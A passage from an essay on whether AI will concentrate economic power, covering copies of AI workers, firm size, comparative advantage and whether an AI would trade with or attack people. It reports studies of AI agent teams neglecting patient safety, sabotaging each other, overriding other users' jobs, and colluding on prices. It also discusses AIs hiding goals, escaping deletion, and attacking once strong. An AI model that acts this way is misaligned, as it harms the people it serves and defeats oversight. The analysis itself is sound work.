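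Workers who are copies may not stay loyal as their experiences diverge. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman proposed a way to prevent this in emulations, which are software imitations of particular human brains. An owner could save an emulation while it was loyal, test that version thoroughly and run any number of copies. After a short period of work, the owner would replace each copy with a fresh one from the saved version, before the working copy's values could drift. Shulman used the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

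Such copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy that all had the same loyalties. If An Lushan could have been copied, the emperor could have replaced him every week with a copy made ten years before his rebellion. Shulman also thought competition would favour superorganisms. If cheap copying pushed wages down to the cost of running an emulation, a lineage with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid the others for hardware. Emulations would have to accept being deleted, and he thought some people would. He cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

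Bostrom discussed superorganisms in a later chapter of *Superintelligence* as one way a world of many powers might still become a singleton.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that resetting copies has drawbacks. Workers adapt to their jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A general restored to last year's state would also have to learn about this year's war from notes. Hanson observed that successful species and organizations share values much more closely on a small scale than on a large one, and he thought property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains that Shulman expected from loyalty. He concluded that organizations of emulations would be at most somewhat larger than today's organizations.

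His pattern comes from animals and people, who cannot copy minds, so it is weak evidence about the drawbacks of sharing values among copies. His point about specialization applies better to AI copies. Today's language models usually start each conversation from the same weights. This gives developers Shulman's reset automatically, but the models also lose much of what they learned on the job.

### Obeying one person or holding the same values

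Copies can pursue one goal because they all obey the same principal (the person or group they act for), or because they all want the same outcome. One reader argued in the comments on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* that either would help copies work together. Obedient copies can delegate tasks to one another, and copies with the same values can trust one another.

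If a company's founders fall out and give conflicting orders to obedient AI copies, the copies will work against each other. Copies that share values don't need orders to cooperate, so a quarrel among the founders wouldn't divide them. But they might also keep cooperating after their owner told them to stop, or cooperate with copies that belong to a rival.

Shared values unite copies only if the values concern the state of the world rather than the copy that holds them. Emperor Charles V and the king of France both wanted Milan, which made them rivals. Two copies that each want to keep running, or to control more chips, are likewise rivals if there are only enough chips for one of them. An emulation of an ordinary person would probably have many wishes of this kind.

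### Alignment as an agency problem

Dai's argument assumes that the workers are already loyal. Making them loyal is the problem of AI alignment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this problem to writing an employment contract. No contract can cover every situation, and neither can the rewards used in training, so with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In several incidents in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents did things their developers had not wanted.

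An owner who replaces staff with copies therefore trades many small agency problems for one large one. A dishonest clerk steals alone, and other employees may report the theft. But if a flaw in training gave every copy the same unwanted aim, there might be no honest colleague to report it. Poor alignment thus threatens the owner's control, though the copies could still coordinate very well with each other.

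A model that is aligned when one copy works alone can also become less aligned when copies work as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because each treatment cost $4,000. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost $108,000, or $1,080 per patient.

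The agents had to choose between safety and savings, and teams tended to favor savings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a task to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap in ethics scores, and most of the other models had smaller gaps.

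Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the result largely to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own parts of the program, were less likely to test the whole, and more often ignored or excused harm they noticed. No agent in these teams gained anything by shirking, so Holmstrom's theorem doesn't explain the result. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was about 4 points. That doesn't prove these behaviours caused the gap, since a team that cared more about safety might both test more and score better. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

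Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable fix was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This safety lead resembles Alchian and Demsetz's monitor but doesn't need a share of the profits to do the job. If such fixes work at larger scales, diffusion of responsibility will be much easier for AI firms to solve than shirking is for human firms.

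### Copies that work for different people

Copies conflict more sharply when they have different instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Their instructions did not mention the other instances. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the conflict was never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

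In several of those runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave way. That was sensible for the group, but each loser abandoned what its user had asked for. Agents that readily settle conflicts with one another can be worse at representing their users.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied milder conflicts, in which users' requests competed but left room for compromise. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested two arrangements. Either a single coordinator served all the users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. They normally ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings.

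| What the users shared | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

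In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Selfishness explains only part of this. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. The personal assistants' messages usually reached the agent that placed the order, but often only after it had committed.

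A different fix worked in each setting. Adding a leader who ranked jobs by value let the computing teams beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users. In the clinic, clearer booking rules raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, also above the coordinator. A leader made almost no difference for the assistants. However, software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while retrying alone rescued 46%.

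These results give some support to Dai, because one agent that saw every request usually did better than several that each served one person. The remedies weaken that support, because separate users could adopt booking rules or message checks without handing their affairs to a single owner. Rival firms would find it harder to arrange a leader, and Paliskara and colleagues caution that nobody may be able to appoint one.

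Neither study shows how well copies could cooperate if trained to do so. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will stop relying on elaborate prompts to organize teams of agents. The number of truces among Mythos 5 agents suggests that some of these conflicts may not last long.

### When many companies are not many actors

People usually count AI actors by counting the companies or countries that own the systems, but that count could be too high if systems with different owners cooperate. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that it may be useful to think of many cooperating AI agents as one AGI. Another reader of the essay on the August dispute argued that AIs from the same developer may coordinate better with each other than with AIs from other developers. Firms would then have a reason to use the same model as their suppliers and customers,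 which could spread one model through much of the economy even if no firms merged.

Copies of an AI can behave alike without working together as a single actor. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on one model reacted the same way to a shared traffic warning and kept avoiding the emptier road. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine agents wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. In Anthropic's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at once.

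Collusion on prices is a greater concern. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each instructed to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. Agents don't need shared weights to collude. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence that simpler pricing programs have done so, including some at German petrol stations. The members of a cartel are still separate actors, though, because each can gain by secretly cutting its price.

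Binding agreements would remove that temptation, and AI systems may be able to make them in a way that people can't. Suppose two sellers earn $10 each if both charge a high price and $4 each if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $15 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, each does better by charging the low price, whatever the other does. Now suppose each seller hands the decision to a program that can read the other's code. If both choose a program that charges the high price when the other program is identical to it and the low price otherwise, they earn $10 each. A seller who switches to a different program faces the low price and earns at most $4, so neither has a reason to switch. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004.

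Two firms using the same model would not necessarily have identical programs, because each adds its own instructions and data. Each would also need proof that the code it inspected was the code the other was running. Shulman suggested a solution for rival states run by different superorganisms. Copies from both sides would form joint inspection teams, work inside a program that both sides could examine, and each have an independent way to raise the alarm. He thought extending such agreements could combine many superorganisms into a global singleton.

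Whether AI systems in rival companies count as separate actors therefore depends on what they do when their owners' interests conflict. If each system sides with its owner, the companies can still restrain one another, even if they all rent the same model. But if the systems make agreements among themselves and enforce them, having ten companies could provide no more of a check than having one.

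## Local knowledge and the choice between managing and buying

Even if an owner's AI workers were all loyal and nothing was lost in passing messages between them, the owner would still have to decide what they should do. That requires knowing what people want, what is running short and which machines are idle. Much of this is known only to people close to the work, and some economists have long argued that no central authority can collect it.

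### Hayek's argument

In the 1930s the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and adjusting them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. Hayek (1945) replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the board would never have the knowledge it needed.

Friedrich Hayek granted that a committee of experts might master scientific knowledge, but not knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics leave this knowledge out because their compilers lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences can affect what someone should do. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

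That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine closed or somebody found a new use for tin.

Hayek's argument is about who should make decisions, not who should own the business. A supermarket chain can own every shop and still let each manager choose what to stock. Local knowledge therefore limits the size of firms only if separate owners use it better than employees do, or if a firm needs prices that only other firms can provide.

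### Why a firm might need outside prices

The economist Murray Rothbard made the argument about prices in 1962, in a book now published as *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*. His imaginary Jones Company spends 100 ounces of gold making a component. A second plant adds 15 ounces' worth of labour and land and sells the finished product for 140 ounces.

The company is profitable, but Jones, its owner, also wants to know which plant earns the profit. If other firms sell the same component for 103 ounces, the first plant has turned 100 ounces into 103, a return of 3%, which is less than the 5% interest the money could have earned elsewhere. The second plant has turned 118 ounces into 140, a return of about 19% (Rothbard's book gives 29%, an arithmetic slip). Jones should consider closing the first plant and buying the component. If nobody else made the component, Jones would have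 no market price for it and could not tell which plant was earning the profit. Rothbard concluded that no firm could profitably take over the whole market for any good used in production, and that one firm owning everything would be in "complete economic chaos".

In *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* (1996), Peter Klein developed the problem of economic calculation into a theory of the maximum size of a firm. He separated this problem from shirking, because even if everyone works hard, someone has to know what to tell them to do. He also cited the explanation that Soviet planners managed at all because they could look up prices in capitalist countries.

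Even if this is right, the limit is loose. On Peter Klein's reading, one other producer is enough to provide an outside price, so a single firm could own 90% of every industry. The limit is also less absolute than Rothbard thought, because a large enough advantage of size could outweigh the lack of a market price. Car makers, for example, build engine blocks that fit only their own cars and have no market price. They accept some guesswork in their accounts because designing the parts together is worth it.

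Lange thought computers had settled the matter, writing in 1965 that a planner could put all the equations of supply and demand on one and have the answer in less than a second. Rothbard objected that real economic calculation has nothing to do with solving equations. Hayek was less dismissive in his essay, accepting that a single mind with all the data could put a number on each resource's value.

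Suppose a firm owns the only tin mine. A kilo of tin earns $8 in solder and $5 in cans, and there is enough tin for all the solder and some of the cans. One more kilo would go into cans, so tin is worth $5 a kilo to the firm, even though nobody trades it. A computer can calculate such values for many goods at once, as Lange argued. But somebody first has to find out that solder earns $8 and cans earn $5, and gathering such facts is the problem Hayek raised.

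### How AI could move control to the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can gather many of those facts. It can read old paper records, learn unwritten skills from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer with detailed sales data may now know more than the shopkeeper.

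Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig use a model with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. No contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning the neighbourhood's tastes. All three parties put in their effort first and bargain over the profit afterwards. Whoever owns a café can threaten to run it without the others, so ownership affects how much each party receives and therefore how hard each works.

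The model divides the profit by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. A manager joins before headquarters in half of these orders, when only headquarters has joined in a sixth, and last in a third. Suppose some extra effort by one manager is worth $60 when that manager's café works with headquarters, and the manager could get 40% of that alone.

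- If the manager owns the café, the effort brings a sixth of $60, which is $10, plus half of $24, which is $12. The total is $22.
- If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager has nothing to run alone and loses the $12. But headquarters can coordinate the two cafés, which multiplies the $60 by some number λ, so the manager receives $10 × λ.

The manager's share when all three work together is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison. Central ownership gives the manager a stronger incentive if λ is above 2.2. In general, with α as the fraction a manager can get alone, the condition is

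λ > 1 + 3α

Central ownership also makes headquarters work harder, so it can be better overall even when λ is lower than this.

Now suppose that only the local managers can hold local knowledge. When headquarters bargains with one manager, it can do nothing with the other café because it lacks the knowledge to run it. The manager's share therefore no longer includes the gain from coordination, leaving $10 under central ownership, compared with $22 under local ownership. This extends Hayek's conclusion from decisions to ownership. If AI lets headquarters acquire the local knowledge, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

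Headquarters also has to process what it learns. If there are N cafés and it can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.4, λ must be above 7.0 to meet this condition if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but only above 1.4 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

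These results depend on λ. Two cafés that share suppliers and a brand may gain a lot from coordination, but a café and a hospital probably gain almost nothing. If λ is 1, central ownership weakens the managers' incentives, so a firm should buy an unrelated business only if the extra effort from headquarters is worth more than the effort the managers stop making. But in this model, local ownership helps only by motivating managers. If headquarters could replace them with copies that worked hard without a share of the profit, that advantage would disappear too.

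### The evidence from retailing

In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a central system was generating each store's orders. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest American retailers' share of the industry rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. They also cite research in which firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

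This fits their predictions, but other evidence fits less well. Bloom and colleagues found that software for gathering a company's data gave plant managers more say in decisions, and that their say shrank only when communication became easier. American corporate concentration was also rising long before computers, so information technology can be at most part of the cause.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give two reasons why an economy run entirely by AI might stay decentralized. The first is that signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions from Earth, so the space agency lets it decide for itself. But the agency still owns the rover, so delay is a poor reason to have separate owners. The second is that contracts between machines would still be incomplete. AIs that keep inventing products and strategies also keep creating situations that nobody planned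 for, and whoever faces such a situation may need the right to decide what to do.

### When markets get cheaper too

AI also makes it cheaper to buy from other firms. Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents might find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that suppliers keep them, all at very low cost. An agent can bargain with many sellers at once and keep going for months. The analysis leaves out superintelligence. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems. Job applicants with AI can flood employers with tailored letters, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare.

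A firm's size depends on whether the cost of buying tasks or the cost of organizing them in-house falls further. Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier example makes a product that takes 200 tasks. It pays $100 in transaction costs for each task it buys, and organizing its *n*th task in-house costs $2 × *n*.

| | Cost of buying a task | Cost of organizing the *n*th task | Tasks in-house | Tasks bought | Total cost |
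|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $2 × *n* | 50 | 150 | $17,550 |
| AI helps markets more | $20 | $1 × *n* | 20 | 180 | $3,810 |
| AI helps management more | $50 | $0.40 × *n* | 125 | 75 | $6,900 |
| AI makes markets less trustworthy | $150 | $1 × *n* | 150 | 50 | $18,825 |

Both costs fall by at least half in the second and third rows, but the firm shrinks in one and more than doubles in the other. The firm would do all 200 tasks itself only if the cost of organizing fell by three quarters relative to the cost of buying.

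The last row is a possibility Noah Smith raises in *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?* (Noahpinion, 2026). The internet made outsourcing easier. In France, firms that got broadband in the 2000s spent more on outside services and employed a narrower range of occupations. AI might make outsourcing harder, because it can be used to invent a supplier, complete with a website and fake satisfied customers. Even a genuine AI supplier may behave differently next month, so buyers would have to keep checking it. If those checks are expensive, firms will prefer to do more work themselves. Smith expects a huge number of one-person businesses alongside a few giant companies.

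The costs of managing and buying may well fall together, since an AI agent that can check a supplier's work can also check a department's. But firms will still have reasons to hide plans and data from suppliers that might deceive them or help a competitor, while copies of an AI inside one firm can read everything. This difference favours larger firms, and better AI does not obviously remove it.

Klein and Wieczorek, who have a commercial interest in smaller firms, expect the outcome to vary by industry. Where knowledge is stable, as in logistics and manufacturing, they think cheaper management will have the larger effect, so firms will grow. In law, medicine and software, knowledge changes fast, and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. That is a good argument for specialists but a weaker one for small firms, because the specialist with the most clients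 has the lowest cost per client.

Klein and Wieczorek's prediction also depends on buyers being able to check each supplier's work separately. This is realistic for research reports, but in a bank's ledger every entry has to agree with the others, so the amount of checking can grow with the square of the number of suppliers. They expect work like the ledger to stay integrated. For other work, they predict a few massive firms that route tasks between many tiny ones.

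Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh see data as a reason for firms to grow. AI agents produce records as they work, and a firm can use those records to train better agents and copy the improvement to all of them at once. If skills learned in one industry also help in others, one firm could profitably enter many industries. They describe a model in which an economy of many specialized firms suddenly changes into one with a few large firms that each span many industries. The model by Imas and colleagues left out this link between industries.

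A developer might get the same data from its customers without owning their businesses, if they are willing to share it. A hospital or bank that fears training its own replacement will refuse, which would give the developer a reason to buy one.

### What firms that use AI look like so far

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies American startups built around AI. According to HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, these startups were about 25% smaller than others in a sample of nearly 2,900 that had been through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, but only 12% smaller in a broader sample of venture-backed companies. The paper's abstract adds that the AI startups' shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, while investors valued them about as highly as the others.

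Gupta, Qian and colleagues used the release of ChatGPT to test how AI affects startups in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026). Startups whose work was more exposed to AI cut staff within two quarters and then grew faster. Venture capitalists made smaller and more frequent investments, and new firms made up for the jobs lost at existing ones. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, described the result as "not more jobs, but more firms" in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026).

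Americans have also been starting more businesses. Applications jumped during the pandemic and were still high in 2024, according to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion. But the number of businesses with no employees has been rising since 2008, long before today's AI, and Smith attributes the rise partly to tax changes and easier access to health insurance.

These figures count staff, which is a poor measure of where a firm's boundary lies. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, reports that AI startups spend as much as ever but have shifted money from payroll to tokens. A startup that rents a model instead of hiring programmers is buying work it would otherwise have managed, so its boundary shrinks and the model's developer grows.

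### Planning an economy that contains other AIs

Klein and Wieczorek write that no central planner, "human or AI", can process all the information needed to coordinate a large, fast-moving system. They base this claim on research about human limits, so it is still an assumption for AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the share of decisions that must stay local to shrink as machines process and send information faster.

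An advanced AI might well have planned the economy of 1945 better than the people in it did, but it would have to plan an economy in which everyone else has AI too. A stock trader with today's computers could have made a fortune in 1965, but has no such advantage now because other traders have them as well. To out-plan independent firms, a central AI would need more information than all their AIs combined, including information about how they would react to its plan.

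Those firms would also have reasons to withhold what they know. Hayek's shipper might be unable to put some of his knowledge into words. An AI could write all of its knowledge down, but its owner might refuse to share it or might lie about it. The central AI would have to pay for the information or buy the firm. As long as others have comparable AI, Hayek's conclusion seems likely to hold for a planner trying to direct businesses it doesn't own.

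The argument from local knowledge is much weaker if one owner already has all the AIs. Loyal copies would have no reason to lie to each other. They could make decisions locally and use internal prices, such as $5 for tin, to account for shortages elsewhere. The owner would mainly lack people willing to bet against its judgment. In a market, someone who thinks everyone else is wrong about a product can risk their own money and get rich if they are right. To get the same benefit, a single owner would have to fund projects it expected to fail, and copies that shared its blind spots would be poor at suggesting which ones.

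## What gains from trade and specialization do and do not imply

An owner that could plan and staff everything itself might still gain by trading with others. Economists teach that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, and some expect a very capable AI to keep trading with people and other AIs for this reason. Trade would then leave room for many actors, but only if the stronger side would rather buy what it wants than take it, and would rather buy from outsiders than make it itself.

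### Specialization under one owner

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory, where one worker draws out the wire, another straightens it and a third cuts it. In his chapter *Of the Division of Labor*, ten such workers make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Working alone and untrained, none could have made twenty a day. Specializing therefore raised output per worker at least 240-fold.

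Specialization doesn't require many owners, whether the specialists are people or the parts of Hanson's AI. The ten pin makers in Adam Smith's example shared a workshop, where one employer could pay them all, and they did not buy half-finished pins from each other.

Adam Smith also argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialize. A village buys too few pins to keep someone busy sharpening them all day, so that job depends on selling to a larger market, such as a country. This is a reason to exchange goods over a wide area, though one very large firm could also move them between its own departments.

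### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), gave a reason to trade even with a less productive partner. In his example, England and Portugal each make cloth and wine. The table shows how many workers each country needs for a year to make a given amount of each.

| | One unit of cloth | One unit of wine | One of each, without trade | One of each, with trade |
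|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 | 200 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 | 160 |

Portugal needs fewer workers than England to make either cloth or wine. But if England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine, and they trade one unit of each, England saves 20 workers and Portugal saves 10 compared with each country making one unit of both goods itself.

England and Portugal both gain from trade because they give up different amounts of cloth to make a unit of wine. The 120 workers who make it in England could instead make 1.2 units of cloth, while the 80 who make it in Portugal could make only 0.89. Portugal therefore has a comparative advantage in wine, and England has one in cloth. Even a country that is worse than its partner at making everything can't have a comparative disadvantage in everything.

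Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this to AI, treating time as the scarce resource for people and computing power as the scarce resource for AI. An AI might be better than people at both medicine and engineering, but it can't use the same chip for both at once, so it may do better to specialize and leave the rest to others.

Comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two countries divide the gain. Any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine benefits both. At a price of 0.9, England saves the work of 30 people on each unit of wine it buys, and Portugal saves the work of 1 on each unit it sells. At 1.15, England saves 5 and Portugal saves 23.5.

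Force affected the terms of the real trade between England and Portugal. According to *Following in John Methuen's Early Eighteenth-Century Footsteps* (Watson, 2015), the relationship that Ricardo presented as free trade already systematically favoured the English. Its history included gunboat diplomacy and the appropriation of gold that slaves had mined in Brazil.

The number of competitors also affects the price. If several AI developers sell the same service, they have to undercut each other, and their customers get most of the gain. A single developer could charge each customer almost what the service is worth to them. Trade can therefore benefit both sides even when one seller dominates, but the seller would keep more of the gain.

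### Scarce computing power and human wages

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which Noah Smith first published in 2024, makes the best-known argument that people will keep well-paid work even if AI becomes better than them at every task. Suppose an AI can use the same computing power to provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the AI for engineering and leaving the appointment to the doctor produces $2,200. Using the AI for the appointment produces $1,000, plus the value of whatever the doctor does instead.

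Many technologists replied that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Noah Smith answered that cheap AI makes society richer, that a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, and that some of those uses will always be worth more than replacing a human doctor.

Whether the doctor earns a good living depends on the price of computing power. In the example, a human appointment is worth a fifth as much as an AI appointment. If patients could replace five human appointments with one AI appointment, a human doctor couldn't charge more than a fifth of the AI's price. If the computing power for an AI appointment costs $2,000, that limit is $400, so the doctor can charge the full $200 that a human appointment is worth. If the price falls to $50, the limit is $10, and the doctor can't earn a good living even if medicine is still the doctor's comparative advantage.

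Wages will hold up only if new uses for AI appear as fast as the supply of AI grows, and Ricardo's theory gives no reason to expect that they will. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimated, the total amount of AI work would increase a thousandfold in three years, and the least valuable of that work would have to be worth as much as the least valuable work AI does now.

Several replies to arguments of this kind distinguish having work from living well on it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above subsistence. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of their present wages. Maxwell Tabarrok, who is more optimistic, agreed in *AGI will not make labor worthless* with a reader who objected that guaranteed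 work might not pay enough to eat.

Horses are the usual warning against relying on comparative advantage. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, according to a reader's comment on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. Horses could still pull carts, but the land for their stables and the labor to look after them had become more valuable in other uses.

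Ricardo's example leaves out this danger because it takes each country's workforce as given, and Portugal could not add workers by using land that fed the English. An AI company can add to its workforce by building another data centre, which may need the same land and electricity that people need. Tabarrok thinks people are in a better position than horses because they can use new technology, own AI and spend their income on each other's services. Those are good reasons for optimism about people who own something, but they don't follow from comparative advantage.

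Noah Smith takes the horse example seriously too. When he republished the essay two years later, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain, and that it depended on some limit that applied to AI but not to people. Energy is not such a limit, but he doubted that it would be the main bottleneck, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He still favoured laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. If people need those laws, they depend on government as well as trade for protection.

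In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about which resource matters. They imagine an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people to maintain its servers, because controlling a robot would use chips that could be finding primes. If it is short of energy, it would rather do the maintenance itself and take the energy that keeps people alive.

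People may also become less useful. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) suggests that people who expect to lose to AI may stop learning difficult skills. Their productivity could fall so far that replacing them would save energy even in the work where they had a comparative advantage.

Even if Noah Smith's argument is right, it implies only that people would still find paid work, not that rival owners of AI would survive. One company could own all the AI in the world and still find it worthwhile to hire human doctors. Smith acknowledged that a few owners might become fabulously rich while most people got a small pay rise.

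### When trade beats seizure

Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency, so he assumed that each country was free to refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal instead. The dictator should still have the Portuguese make whatever they are relatively best at, but doesn't need to pay them. Comparative advantage would then determine who does which work, while the workers' welfare would be up to the dictator.

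Salib and Goldstein use game theory to work out when an AI would rather trade than attack. They start with people and a misaligned AI that cannot make binding deals with each other. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If one side attacks by surprise, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

One proposal for avoiding conflict between humans and AIs is to give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. In the game used to model this, each exchange earns each side only 3 points, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking.

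This calculation counts a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3/*d* points. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, trade would be worth more than a successful attack only if the AI discounted the future by less than about 20% a year. With one exchange a week, the limit would be about 3%. The AI should also count the risk that trade will end anyway, for example because people attack first.

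The payoffs are invented, so these percentages aren't estimates for any real AI, but they show that patience matters as much as the gains from trade. Fear matters too, because an AI that expects an attack gets 1,000 points by attacking and nothing by trading. Mutual attack is therefore still a stable outcome. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would help each side expect peace from the other.

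Conflict also destroys things that both sides want. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40%.

But suppose the AI were 99% likely to win and the war would destroy only 1%. The AI could then expect 98% from war, and people 1%. Some peaceful splits would still be better for both, but they would all leave people with less than 2%. That might be plenty in a vastly richer world, but 2% of today's world output is about $300 per person per year.

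The odds of winning a war can also change after the two sides make a deal. An AI could trade peacefully while it was weak, use the proceeds to become stronger, and attack once it could win easily. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this risk, though they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore the losses it would suffer in a war. They suggest forbidding AIs to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. Those rules would have to work before the AI became strong enough to break them safely.

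Matthew Barnett, now at the AI startup Mechanize, makes the most direct case for peace through law in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He expects the first AIs with goals of their own to be too weak to take over the world. If people can delete or modify these AIs at will, the AIs have good reason to hide their goals or escape. Being able to own property would give them less to fear from being open. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money to buy them, whereas stealing them might get it shut down.

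One reader replied that the paperclip AI would choose whatever produced the most paperclips, legal or not. Suppose it could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. On average it would have 1.2 times its present wealth, so it should take the gamble. Barnett had cited research by the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. The reader objected that such a bargain could be extortion, because people could pay the AI not to start the pandemic and then face a larger demand five minutes later.

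Barnett's argument works best for an AI that the law can catch and punish, and that has more to lose than to gain from crime. If weaker AIs come first, as he assumes, such AIs will probably exist for a time. Property rights would protect people much less from an AI that could defeat the police, unless other powerful actors also enforced those rights.

### Colonial trade that turned into rule

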